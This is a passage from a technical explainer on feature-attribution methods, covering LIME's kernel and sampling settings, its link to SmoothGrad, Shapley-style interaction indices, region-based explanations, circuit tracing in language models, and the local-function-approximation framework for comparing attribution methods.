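### How local LIME is

The default kernels are surprisingly wide. In the tabular software, a copy with every feature moved to another bin still gets a weight of 0.51, compared with 1 for a copy with none moved. In the image software, a photograph with half its segments switched off gets a weight of 0.50. Each segment is switched off with probability one half, so a typical copy has lost about half of the picture. Sarpong and Commey list the choice of neighbourhood among the assumptions behind every LIME explanation, and the default neighbourhood includes inputs very different from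 the original.

The weights also ignore how far a feature has moved. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an input (1, 1, 1). Tabular LIME gives more weight to the copy (1, 1, 10000), with one feature switched off, than to (1, 2, 2), with two switched off.

They illustrate the consequences with a model whose output is 2·x2² if x1 is positive and −x2² otherwise. With x2 = 2, the output jumps from −4 to 8 as x1 crosses zero. LIME gives x1 the same attribution at every positive value, because switching x1 off has the same effect at all of them. A linear fit to inputs that are actually nearby gives x1 a large coefficient only close to the jump.

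When x1 is slightly negative, this linear fit gives x1 a positive coefficient. That is correct as a slope, because raising x1 a little would raise the output by 12. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues call the fit misleading because the low value of x1 is holding the output down, but their objection applies only if the user wants the coefficient to measure x1's contribution to the output.

LIME with on/off parts is therefore closer to Shapley values than its name suggests. For a linear model, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficient of a segment is the sum over its pixels of

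weight · (pixel value − replacement value)

This is the pixels' contribution relative to the replacement image, and it doesn't depend on the kernel width. Likewise, in the loan model, if "off" means the typical successful applicant's value, LIME gives +60, −50 and −90, not the slopes. In the saturated example, if "off" means 0, LIME gives 1.

Garreau and Mardaoui also compared LIME on photographs with Integrated Gradients summed over each segment. They divided the number of segments in both methods' top five by the number in either. The average was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, but 0.35 for Inception V3, a much larger network, meaning that the two lists typically shared two or three segments. Both averages are well above the 0.05 or so expected from random choice, but the similarity weakens as models become more complicated.

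### Settings that change LIME's output

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists the kernel width, the distance measure and the way of altering the input as sensitive settings that users have to tune. The kernel width can even change the sign of a coefficient. Suppose switching on x1 adds 1 when x2 is on and subtracts 2 when x2 is off. Under the weights above, its coefficient is

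(1 − 2p) / (1 + p)

which is positive for p below ½ and negative above it. Garreau and von Luxburg observed such a reversal in a model trained on data about wines, and called it worrying.

The segments matter too. Garreau and Mardaoui study a detector that outputs 1 if all the pixels of some shape are bright, and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one segment, that segment gets a coefficient of 1. If it is spread over s segments and the kernel is wide, each gets about

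1 / 2^(s−1)

Two segments get ½ each, but five get only 1/16 each, a total of less than a third of the output. The drop from 1 to ½ happens even if only a sliver of the shape is in a second segment. Segments that people would not recognise as objects can therefore make an important object look unimportant. *LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that image noise, partly hidden objects and patterns such as zebra stripes disrupt the segments, and it lets users draw their own. This helps a doctor who knows where a skin lesion ends, but it makes the attribution depend on who draws the outline.

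The bins of the tabular software have a similar effect. For a linear model, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that a feature's coefficient is its weight times the difference between the average value in its own bin and the mean of the averages in the other bins. Suppose the data are spread evenly from −10 to 10 and the feature has the value 1:

- With four bins, its own bin averages 2.5 and the others average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33 times the weight.
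- With five bins, its own bin averages 0 and so do the others, so the coefficient is 0 whatever the weight.

In this test on a model with ten features, increasing the number of bins from four to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero. Inputs in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from random error, but two nearly identical inputs on either side of a boundary can get very different ones. With four bins, moving the feature from −1 to 1 changes the coefficient from −3.33 to +3.33 times the weight.

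The ridge penalty usually makes little difference, because thousands of altered copies outweigh it. A narrow kernel changes this by giving most copies almost no weight. With 1,000 copies in the running example, each feature gets:

| p | Without a penalty | With a ridge penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

A user who narrows the kernel to make LIME more local may get coefficients that are small because of the regularization penalty, not because of the model.

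LIME's random sampling adds error. With a wide kernel, no penalty and 1,000 copies, the standard error of each coefficient in the running example is about 0.016. This is small compared with ½, but the two features are exactly tied, so chance decides which ranks first in each run. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this uncertainty.

The problem is worse for photographs with many segments. A detector that needs five segments responds to only about one in 32 random copies, so nearly all the outputs are 0. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) finds that such unbalanced samples lead to poor explanations, and changes the sampling to correct the imbalance.

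That paper also advises reading only the ratios between coefficients, not their absolute sizes. Even the ratios can mislead for tabular data. In an experiment in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020), two features had slopes of the same size, but LIME gave one a much larger coefficient.

### LIME with Gaussian noise gives the same result as SmoothGrad

LIME describes slopes if it adds Gaussian noise to the features instead of switching parts of the input off. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) define such a version, C-LIME, in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. C-LIME gives every noisy copy the same weight and fits a linear model without a penalty. They prove that its coefficients equal SmoothGrad's attributions on average if both methods use the same noise.

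The proof is short for one feature. Let a be a noisy copy of x, with probability density ρ(a). The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of a and f(a) divided by the variance of a, which is σ². The covariance is

cov(a, f(a)) = ∫ (a − x)·f(a)·ρ(a) da

For Gaussian noise, ρ'(a) = −(a − x)·ρ(a)/σ², so we can replace (a − x)·ρ(a) with −σ²·ρ'(a) and integrate by parts:

cov(a, f(a)) = −σ² ∫ f(a)·ρ'(a) da = σ² ∫ f'(a)·ρ(a) da

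The last integral is the average slope over the noisy copies, which SmoothGrad computes. Dividing by σ² completes the proof. The identity is called Stein's lemma. With several features and independent noise, least squares determines each coefficient separately, so the same argument applies to each. In the running example, C-LIME therefore also gives (1 + σ², 2).

Integration by parts requires a model without jumps. Agarwal and colleagues leave this condition out of their theorem, and decision trees violate it. If a tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 1, its slope is zero everywhere else, so SmoothGrad gives 0. C-LIME with σ = 1 gives 0.40 at the jump, because a line fitted to the outputs at the noisy inputs slopes upwards. C-LIME is therefore more informative than SmoothGrad for tree models.

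Agarwal and colleagues tested the result on small neural networks trained on simulated data, company bankruptcies and online shopping. The two methods nearly agreed with as few as 100 noisy copies, far fewer than their theory requires. SmoothGrad converged faster, probably because each copy gives it a slope for every feature, while C-LIME gets only one output from each. They also proved that, as the input moves, both attributions change no faster than the model's largest gradient divided by 2σ. More noise thus makes the explanation more stable, but it also makes the explanation describe a wider neighbourhood.

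Because of this equivalence, one method can sometimes replace the other in practice. Robust recourse algorithms look for changes a rejected applicant could make to be accepted, even if the lender later modifies its model. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) replaced LIME with SmoothGrad in such an algorithm, and the effort required to make the recommended changes hardly differed. Both methods served as linear approximations of the model, so we would expect them to agree.

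The equivalence between C-LIME and SmoothGrad does not extend to LIME with on/off parts. In the saturated example with σ = 1, C-LIME gives 0.159 and on/off LIME gives 1. Papers often call both versions LIME, so readers can't tell from the name alone whether a coefficient is a slope or a contribution. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), for instance, uses "LIME" for a version that fits a ridge regression to 200 copies of the input with added Gaussian noise, weighted by a Gaussian kernel of width 0.1. Multiplying Gaussian noise by a Gaussian kernel gives a narrower Gaussian, so apart from the ridge penalty, this version estimates SmoothGrad with a smaller σ. The usual kernel formula would give a copy at distance 0.5 a weight of about four in a million, so unless the noise is also small, very few of the 200 copies affect the result.

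### How well the linear model fits

LIME's coefficients describe the linear model g, and they describe the original model only as far as g fits it. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it. In the running example with a wide kernel and no penalty, g predicts 0.75 at the explained input instead of 1, and accounts for two-thirds of the variance in the outputs. The interaction accounts for the other third. With p = 0.1, g accounts for 95% of the variance, even though the features still interact. A good fit may therefore only mean that the kernel gives little weight to the copies that would reveal the interaction.

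*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) follows this advice by measuring the fit separately for each photograph and taking it into account when interpreting the LIME map. This precaution takes little extra work because LIME has already computed everything needed.

Recent tests suggest that poor fits are common. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) proposed a nonlinear alternative to LIME and found that, at LIME's default kernel width, LIME's errors were larger and varied more between inputs. *SymTorch* (2026) fitted formulas to neural networks around five inputs in each of eight tabular datasets, and these also matched the networks much better than LIME did. The better fit, which both papers present as an advantage, helps predict what the model will do nearby. But a formula that contains x1·x2² does not give one number per feature, so anyone who wants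 a feature attribution from it still has to decide how to divide the interaction between x1 and x2.

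## Reporting interactions separately or removing them

In the running example, x1·x2² at (1, 1), the whole change in output is an interaction. Complete methods must divide it between the two features, and they divide it differently. An analyst can avoid dividing it by giving the interaction its own score, by explaining a model or a range of inputs with fewer interactions, or by holding part of the model fixed so that the interaction disappears.

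### Scores for pairs of features

An interaction index gives scores to groups of features as well as to single features. In the running example, x1 and x2 would get 0 each and the pair would get 1, so the analyst doesn't have to choose λ. But a model with ten features would have 1,023 scores, too many for most people to read. Analysts often stop at pairs, which leaves 55 scores, but they then need a rule for handling interactions among three or more features.

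Three well-known indices start from the same quantity, the interaction between features i and j when the features in a group T already have their explained values:

Δij(T) = f(x_T∪ij) − f(x_T∪i) − f(x_T∪j) + f(x_T)

- The Shapley interaction index, which comes from game theory, treats i and j as a single feature and puts all the features in a random order. The pair's score is the average of Δij(T), where T contains the features before the pair. Single features keep their Shapley values.
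- The Shapley–Taylor index comes from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. A single feature gets the change it causes alone, starting from the baseline. A pair gets the average of Δij(T) over random orders, where T contains only the features that come before both i and j.
- Faith-Shap, which Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, propose, chooses the scores that best reproduce the model's outputs when only some features are on.

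For Faith-Shap, this means minimising

Σ_S μ(S) · [ f(x_S) − f(x') − (sum of the scores of all features and pairs within S) ]²

The fit must be exact when all n features are on. For a smaller group of s features, the weight μ(S) is (n − 1) / (C(n, s)·s·(n − s)), where C(n, s) is the number of groups of that size.

The definitions look unrelated, but each amounts to a rule for sharing out the interaction terms m(T) from the decomposition into single effects and interactions. If T has t features, with t at least 2, the shares are:

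| Index | Share for each feature in T | Share for each pair in T |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1/t | 1/(t − 1) |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 2 / (t(t − 1)) |
| Faith-Shap | −2(t − 2) / (t(t + 1)) | 6 / (t(t + 1)) |

A two-feature interaction goes to its pair in full under all three rules. The rules differ for larger groups. Take a function that Dhamdhere and colleagues use, with 12 as the coefficient of the last term:

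f(x1, x2, x3) = x1 + x2 + x3 + 12·x1·x2·x3

The explained input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0), so the output rises from 0 to 15.

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of the six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 5 | 6 | 33 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 1 | 4 | 15 |
| Faith-Shap | −1 | 6 | 15 |

The Shapley interaction scores add up to more than twice the output because they count the interaction in both the features' scores and the pairs' scores. The other two indices satisfy completeness but differ on whether a single feature raises the output. Switching on one feature alone raises the output by 1, which matches its Shapley–Taylor score. But the Shapley–Taylor scores predict 6 for two features, when the true output is 2. Faith-Shap spreads the error more evenly, predicting −1 for one feature and 4 for two.

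Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest repairing the Shapley interaction index by subtracting half of each pair's score from both of its features, but object that this can make a feature's score negative. They give that score as 1 − c/3 for a coefficient of c, but it should be 1 − c/6. In this example the repaired scores equal those of Faith-Shap, so their objection applies to Faith-Shap too.

### The usual requirements no longer determine the scores

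Linearity, the dummy property, symmetry and completeness all have natural versions for interaction scores. Shapley values are the only single-feature scores that meet all four requirements with the on/off version of symmetry, but many sets of scores for features and pairs together meet the interaction versions. One set gives every feature its Shapley value and every pair zero, which gives no information about interactions. The Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap also meet all four requirements.

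Each index therefore needs an additional requirement to make it unique. The Shapley interaction index drops completeness and requires the score of i and j to equal i's Shapley value when j is always on minus its value when j is always off. The Shapley–Taylor index requires that interactions among many features never affect the scores of groups below the maximum size, which here are the single features. Faith-Shap requires the scores to be the best fit under some weighting of the groups. Tsai and colleagues consider the first two requirements less natural than the original four, but their own best-fit requirement is also a choice about what the scores are for.

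The Shapley–Taylor index can attribute an output entirely to interactions between pairs when Faith-Shap reports no such interactions. Suppose three people vote and the output is 1 if at least two vote yes. All three vote yes, and the baseline is three no votes. The Shapley–Taylor index gives each person 0, because one yes vote changes nothing alone, and gives each pair ⅓. Faith-Shap gives each person ⅓ and each pair 0. The second yes vote makes the first one count, but the third is redundant, and these two effects cancel in Faith-Shap's best fit.

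Tsai and colleagues illustrate the same problem with 11 people working on a task that needs at least two. A team of two or more produces one unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair in the team, because any two people might not cooperate. The scores for each pair are −0.091 under Faith-Shap, 0 under the Shapley interaction index and +0.1 under Shapley–Taylor. Tsai and colleagues prefer the negative score because adding people to an existing team brings diminishing returns. This makes sense for a manager who already has a team, but someone deciding whether to hire a second person would care more that the hire raises output from 0 to 1.9 units.

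The choice matters less when interactions among three or more features are small. In the earlier example of the firm that buys a good abroad, the three-way term accounts for only 5.5 of the increase of 86. Shapley–Taylor gives amount and price together a score of 12.8 and price alone 44, while Faith-Shap gives them 13.75 and 43.1.

Pair scores can reveal effects that scores for single features don't show. Tsai and colleagues explained a language model that judged whether film reviews were positive. In a review that began "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their score as a pair was +0.818.

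The cost is the number of scores and the number of model runs. An image with 10,000 pixels has about 50 million pairs. Exact scores generally require running the model on every on/off combination, so Tsai and colleagues measured how many runs it took to estimate the pair scores to a fixed accuracy:

| Index | Film reviews, 15 words | Bank marketing data, 17 features |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
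| Shapley–Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction | 3,960 | 10,422 |

Some of Faith-Shap's advantage comes from the estimation method, since its scores were estimated with a regression that favours scores of zero, while scores for the other two were estimated using random orders.

### Merging features that interact

Gosiewska and Biecek (2019), in *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, argue that a list of single-feature contributions misleads people about a non-additive model. Their example is a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For a two-year-old boy in second class, it gives a 96% chance of survival. They explained this prediction with LIME, SHAP and Break Down, which starts from the average prediction and switches the features in a single order:

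| Method | Sex | Class | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break Down: sex, class, age | −0.19 | −0.07 | 0.81 |
| Break Down: sex, age, class | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| SHAP | −0.09 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| LIME | 0.41 | −0.03 | −0.16 |

LIME's disagreement with the other methods is weak evidence of interactions, because its coefficients don't have to add up to the same total. The two Break Down rows are better evidence, because the boy's travelling in second class has a small negative attribution in one order and a large positive one in the other, which couldn't happen in an additive model.

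Their remedy, iBreakDown, first measures how much each feature alone changes the average prediction, and how much each pair changes it beyond the sum of its two features' separate changes. It then works through these amounts from largest to smallest, switching some features singly and others in pairs. The boy's explanation then has one bar for sex and one for age and class together. Based on the table, the joint bar is about +0.75 whichever of the two comes first.

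The joint bar avoids an arbitrary division between age and class, but it mixes their separate effects with their interaction, which Gosiewska and Biecek acknowledge as something to improve. The attributions also still depend partly on order. SHAP, which averages over all orders, gives sex −0.09 instead of −0.19, so the contribution of sex must also change with its position.

Gosiewska and Biecek applied iBreakDown to 50 predictions for each of 28 datasets. With random forests, it found interactions in at least some of the predictions for 26 datasets. But it also found interactions for 8 datasets when the models were supposed to be additive. Gosiewska and Biecek say correlations between the features caused this, but their algorithm as written ignores correlations when it replaces feature values, so it should find no interactions in an additive function. The output scale is a likelier cause,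 because classifiers of this kind usually add up feature effects as log-odds but report probabilities.

### Additive models with a few pairwise terms

Someone who can still choose the model can limit its interactions in advance:

f(x) = c + Σ fi(xi) + Σ fij(xi, xj)

The second sum covers only the chosen pairs. An analyst can plot each fi as a curve and each fij as a heat map without dividing the pairwise terms among single features. Since the model has no interactions among three or more features, the Shapley–Taylor index and Faith-Shap agree exactly.

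Gosiewska and Biecek trained models of this kind for their comparison, using boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. If each tree splits the data only once, the model is additive on the scale where the outputs are added. If each tree can split the data twice in a row, the model can contain interactions between pairs of features but not among three.

A model that leaves out interactions is less accurate when the outcome depends on them. Gosiewska and Biecek point to one dataset on which models with interactions predicted better than the additive one. A bank with similar data would have to weigh better predictions against simpler explanations. Allowing every pair of features to interact also brings back the long list of interactions, so the explanations are clearer only if the model keeps just a few pairs.

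### Dividing the inputs into regions

GRANITE, by Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, keeps the model but explains it separately in different regions of the input space. One of their examples is

f(x) = 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4

where x2 is either 1 or −1, each half the time, and x1 averages zero. On its own, x1 has no effect on the average output, because its effects at the two values of x2 cancel. If the other features are already at their explained values, x1 contributes 3·x1·x2. But among inputs with x2 = 1 the model is simply 3·x1 + x3 + 2·x4 and has no interactions, so both calculations give 3·x1.

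GRANITE searches for such regions automatically. For each feature, it computes a pure effect, with all other features drawn from the data, and a full effect, with all other features set to their values in the instance being explained. Herbinger and colleagues prove that the difference between the two is a weighted sum of interaction terms, so it vanishes if there are no interactions. The algorithm tries many ways to split the data in two by the value of one feature and keeps the split that most reduces these differences. It then splits each part again, up to a chosen depth. Reducing the differences also brings both effects closer to Shapley values, which count each interaction partially.

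The same procedure can reduce the gap between marginal and conditional explanations, which differ when features depend on each other. In the example above, x4 tends to be higher when x3 is 1, and splitting the data by x3 removes this dependence.

Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from ten features such as the hour and the temperature. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained on new data:

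| Disagreement between | Model | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and pure effects | Boosted trees | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| | Neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| | Random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| Conditional and marginal effects | Boosted trees | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| | Neural network | 37% | 15% | 11% |
| | Random forest | 37% | 18% | 16% |

The regions also make sense, since splitting by working day separates days when rentals peak at rush hour from days when they peak in the afternoon. But the percentages may overstate the improvement. If they measure squared differences, as much of the paper's theory does, a typical difference is still a fifth of its original size when 4% remains.

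The bicycle rental data suit GRANITE because the pattern changes abruptly between working days and days off. Herbinger and colleagues say that smooth interactions may need many regions. In the running example, x1·x2² is not additive in any region where both features vary, however small. GRANITE can also leave pairwise interactions in place and remove only those among three or more features. With this setting, it splits the rental data only by working day and reports the joint effect of hour and temperature within each region.

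The explanations are narrower in scope too. A prediction for a working day is now compared only with other working days, so the working-day feature gets an attribution of zero. To find out how much that feature mattered, one has to compare the regions. Memory use also grows with the square of the number of data points, so Herbinger and colleagues used a sample of 1,000.

### Freezing attention in language models

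Language models have so many interactions that listing or splitting them all is impractical. Most are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. Their attention layers copy information from one position in the text to another, and an attention pattern determines how much each position receives from every other. This multiplies the copied information by a weight from the pattern. Both depend on the input, so their product is an interaction.

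Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, removed this interaction by holding the attention patterns fixed. They work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a substitute for the model's other main layers, the multi-layer perceptrons. It consists of millions of internal features, most of which are inactive on any one text. Many respond to a recognisable concept, such as the word "digital".
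2. Run the original model on one text, and freeze its attention patterns at the values they take there. Do the same for normalisation, in which the model divides its internal signals by their overall size.
3. Add a correction for whatever the substitute gets wrong, so that the outputs match the original model's on this text.
4. Draw a graph of how much each active internal feature contributes to later ones.

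With these parts frozen, the input to an internal feature is a weighted sum of the activities of earlier ones. The contribution of feature s to feature t is

(activity of s) · (weight from s to t)

These contributions add up to the input of t, apart from any constant term, so they are unique by the argument for additive models when the baseline is zero activity. This holds only for direct connections, because each internal feature becomes active only above a threshold, so a path through several of them is not linear.

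In the running example, suppose x1 is the information at an earlier position and x2² is the attention it receives. Freezing x2² at 1 turns the function into x1, so x1 gets all the credit and x2 gets none. We would get the same attribution, (1, 0), by changing x2 first and x1 second. Freezing therefore makes the attribution unique because we choose in advance which input gets the credit for the interaction.

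For some texts, the neglected side matters most. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentioned "Aunt Sally" and ended with "Aunt", and the model correctly continued with "Sally". The graph linked this answer to the earlier word "Sally", but didn't show why the model attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to the letter B in the list, but didn't show how the model recognised the right date. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless". The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although the absence of a feature can change an answer.

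The substitute also loses some accuracy. Without corrections, the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original in half of the test texts. The corrections make the outputs match, but they appear in the graph as unexplained contributions, and the two models may still work differently. When Ameisen and colleagues changed the internal signals of both models, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction) but grew less similar over further layers. Training the substitute also takes a lot of compute.

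Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) restored some of the missing information. Each attention score, before the model turns the scores into a pattern, is a sum of products. Each product has one factor from the position that receives information and one from the position that supplies it. The researchers therefore assign values to pairs of internal features, much as an interaction index does. In the Aunt Sally text, important pairs included features for the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed these features from the attention calculation at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common names for aunts instead.

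The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of internal features. The scores also don't fully explain the attention pattern, because attention is divided among positions and one position can receive more of it because the others score poorly. To track which attention layer carries each effect, Kamath and colleagues used another kind of internal feature, which makes contributions through the multi-layer perceptrons non-linear again. In February 2026, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues still described a lack of tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token (*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*).

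### Integrated Gradients on internal connections

Researchers can also score a language model's internal connections without freezing attention. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) do this in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* by adapting Integrated Gradients. They start from edge attribution patching, which compares a text with an altered version, such as one with a different name, and multiplies the change in a component's activity by the gradient of the result at the original text. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that saturation makes this estimate unreliable, because an important component can get a low score.

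The adapted method, EAP-IG, converts the two texts' tokens to numbers and averages the gradient along the straight line between them. Attention patterns and normalisation can change along this line, so the scores can reflect effects that the frozen graphs leave out. But the user must choose an altered text as the baseline and accept the straight line as the rule for dividing interactions. The scores also need not satisfy completeness, because the internal activities don't usually follow straight lines when the input does. For example, if an activity rises from 0 to 1 as t², where t is the fraction of the line covered, and the output is the square of that activity, the output rises by 1 but the score is ⅔.

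Hanna and colleagues test the scores by keeping only the highest-scoring connections and checking whether the model still behaves the same way. The connections selected by EAP-IG preserved the behaviour better than those selected by the single-gradient method. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), which studies how a number mentioned earlier pulls a model's estimates towards it, found the same in seven of eight comparisons. These results are good evidence that averaging the gradients helps to find important connections, but weaker evidence about how much credit each connection should get, because two connections that work only together must both be kept, however a method divides their interaction.

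## Matching the method to the question

The methods described so far give at least six different attributions for the running example, x1·x2² at (1, 1), and each is the right answer to some question.

| Method | x1 | x2 | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1/3 | 2/3 | How does the rise of 1 divide if both features grow from 0 to 1 at the same pace? |
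| Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | How does it divide if the features jump from 0 to 1 one at a time, averaged over both orders? |
| Shapley–Taylor index | 0 | 0 | How much does this feature add alone, starting from the baseline? (The pair gets 1.) |
| Occlusion-1 | 1 | 1 | How far does the output fall if only this feature goes back to 0? |
| LIME with on/off parts, wide kernel | 1/2 | 1/2 | How much does switching this feature on add, averaged over the other feature's two states? |
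| Gradient | 1 | 2 | How fast does the output respond to a tiny change in this feature? |
| Gradient × input | 1 | 2 | What would this feature contribute if its slope at (1, 1) held all the way from 0? |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | 1.04 | 2 | How fast does the average output over noisy copies respond to this feature? |

Someone who wants to raise the output with one small change can use the gradient, which shows that x2 is the feature to change. Someone who wants to know whether the model still works without one of the features can use Occlusion-1, which shows that removing either one loses the whole output.

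Most people instead ask which features were important, and Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that the problems start with this question. They treat an explanation as a statistic, a few numbers that summarise a complicated function much as a mean summarises a dataset. A statistic has an interpretation if it clearly makes some intuitive idea precise. When mathematicians tried to define what a computer can compute, several very different definitions turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that they had captured the idea. Methods for measuring feature importance, by contrast, disagree widely, so they can't all be making the same idea precise.

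Each method in the table has a fairly clear interpretation, although the word "importance" does not. Bordt and colleagues therefore seem too harsh in concluding that attribution methods lack an interpretation. But they are right that few users have ever wanted to know what would happen if all the features grew at the same pace, and their advice to design explanations for specific questions holds even if each method has a clear interpretation.

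### Eight methods as linear fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, put eight methods into one form, which they call local function approximation. The user picks a simple kind of model g, a way of randomly altering the explained input x, and a loss, which measures how badly g matches the original model f on an altered input. The explanation is the g with the lowest average loss:

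g* = argmin over g of E[ loss(f, g, x, ξ) ]

Here ξ is the random alteration. A loss is valid only if an average of zero means that f and g agree on every altered input. In all eight methods g is linear, and its weights are the attributions. The methods differ in the other two choices:

| Method | How the input is altered | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Add Gaussian noise | Slopes |
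| Gradient | Add Gaussian noise, shrinking towards zero | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Add Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiply all features by one random number between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | The same, with the number close to 1 | Slopes |
| LIME | Switch random features off, with exponential weights | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Switch random features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
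| Occlusion | Single out one feature at a time | The fall in output when that feature is off |

A linear model has constant slopes, so fitting one to another model's slopes means finding, for each feature, the constant with the smallest average squared distance from those slopes. That constant is their mean. The fit therefore returns the mean slope over the altered inputs, which is SmoothGrad when the inputs are altered with Gaussian noise. Integrated Gradients uses slopes with respect to the number that multiplies each feature, which introduces the extra factor xi. The baseline in this scheme is always zero.

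KernelSHAP computes Shapley values by weighted regression. Its weights become infinite when all features are on or all are off, so the fit must be exact at the explained input and at the baseline. The attributions therefore satisfy completeness.

The scheme leaves out DeepLIFT, whose results can differ between two networks that compute the same function, and Grad-CAM, which Han and colleagues class with methods whose output can be independent of the model. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) restates the framework and repeats the advice to guard against overfitting, since fitting g to altered inputs is ordinary machine learning. Han and colleagues recommend fitting g on some of the altered inputs and checking it on others, which, as far as they know, LIME programs don't do.

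Some of these neighbourhoods extend far from the input being explained. Integrated Gradients uses inputs all the way down to zero, and KernelSHAP gives its largest weights to inputs with nearly all features on or nearly all off.

### No linear model fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the worst error of the best possible g, over all inputs:

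d = min over g of ( max over inputs of the error of g )

However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its worst error is at least d. The explanation's worst error over all inputs can't be smaller than d, because d is the worst error of the best g. The straight line from x to the input where the explanation does worst is therefore such a neighbourhood.

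For the running example we can see where the bad inputs are. At the four corners of the unit square, every linear model satisfies g(1,1) − g(1,0) − g(0,1) + g(0,0) = 0, while for x1·x2² the same sum is 1. The four errors must make up the difference, so at least one of them is ¼ or more. Here are the errors of three fits, with a constant added to the gradient so that it is exact at (1, 1):

| Fit | (1.01, 1.01) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
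|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.0003 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| LIME, wide kernel | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The gradient is very accurate close to the explained input and very inaccurate at the baseline. LIME spreads its error evenly over the corners, so it is the least accurate of the three at (1, 1) itself.

The theorem is true almost by definition, and it doesn't establish how far away the bad neighbourhood is. If that neighbourhood contains only inputs that never occur, it doesn't matter. But the theorem does rule out searching for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood, which is how people often compare these methods.

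### The model-recovery test

Han and colleagues propose a test for choosing among the methods. If f is linear, a linear explanation could match it perfectly, so the method should return f's weights. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass, but the other five methods return each weight times the feature's value. In the additive loan model, the first three would give 4 for income and the other five would give 240.

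They therefore recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME, or a version of Integrated Gradients without the multiplication by the input for continuous features. For binary features, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or Occlusion, because slopes are not meaningful for such features. They find none of the eight methods suitable for discrete features with more than two values, such as a number of children.

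One argument against on/off methods for continuous features uses the function f(x) = sin(πx) at x = 1. The output is 0 at both the input and the baseline, so a method that only switches x between those two values gives x an attribution of zero, even though the model depends on x and has a slope of −π at that point.

The test is useful for finding the model's weights, but it is not a general test of whether a method is faithful. An attribution of 240 for income is correct as a contribution relative to an income of zero. In the sine example, a contribution of zero is also correct, because the output did not change. The methods that fail the test are meant for the division question, which the test does not cover.

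### The evaluation decides the winner

Han and colleagues tested this on two datasets. One, from the World Health Organization (WHO), has 2,938 records of countries, with 20 features for predicting life expectancy. The other, HELOC, comes from the credit-scoring company FICO and has 9,871 applications for home equity credit, with 24 features for predicting whether the applicant kept up with payments. They trained a linear or logistic regression and three neural networks on each dataset, and explained 100 predictions at a time.

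For the linear model trained on the WHO data, the gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input recovered the weights times the inputs, as the theory predicts. Results on the HELOC data were similar.

The more interesting experiment compared the methods on a neural network. For each prediction, the researchers took the features that a method ranked lowest and altered them. If the ranking is good, the prediction should hardly move. They altered the features in two ways, and each way had its own winners:

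| Alteration | Methods that did best |
|---|---|
| Set the features to zero | LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, Integrated Gradients, gradient × input |
| Add Gaussian noise | Gradient, SmoothGrad |

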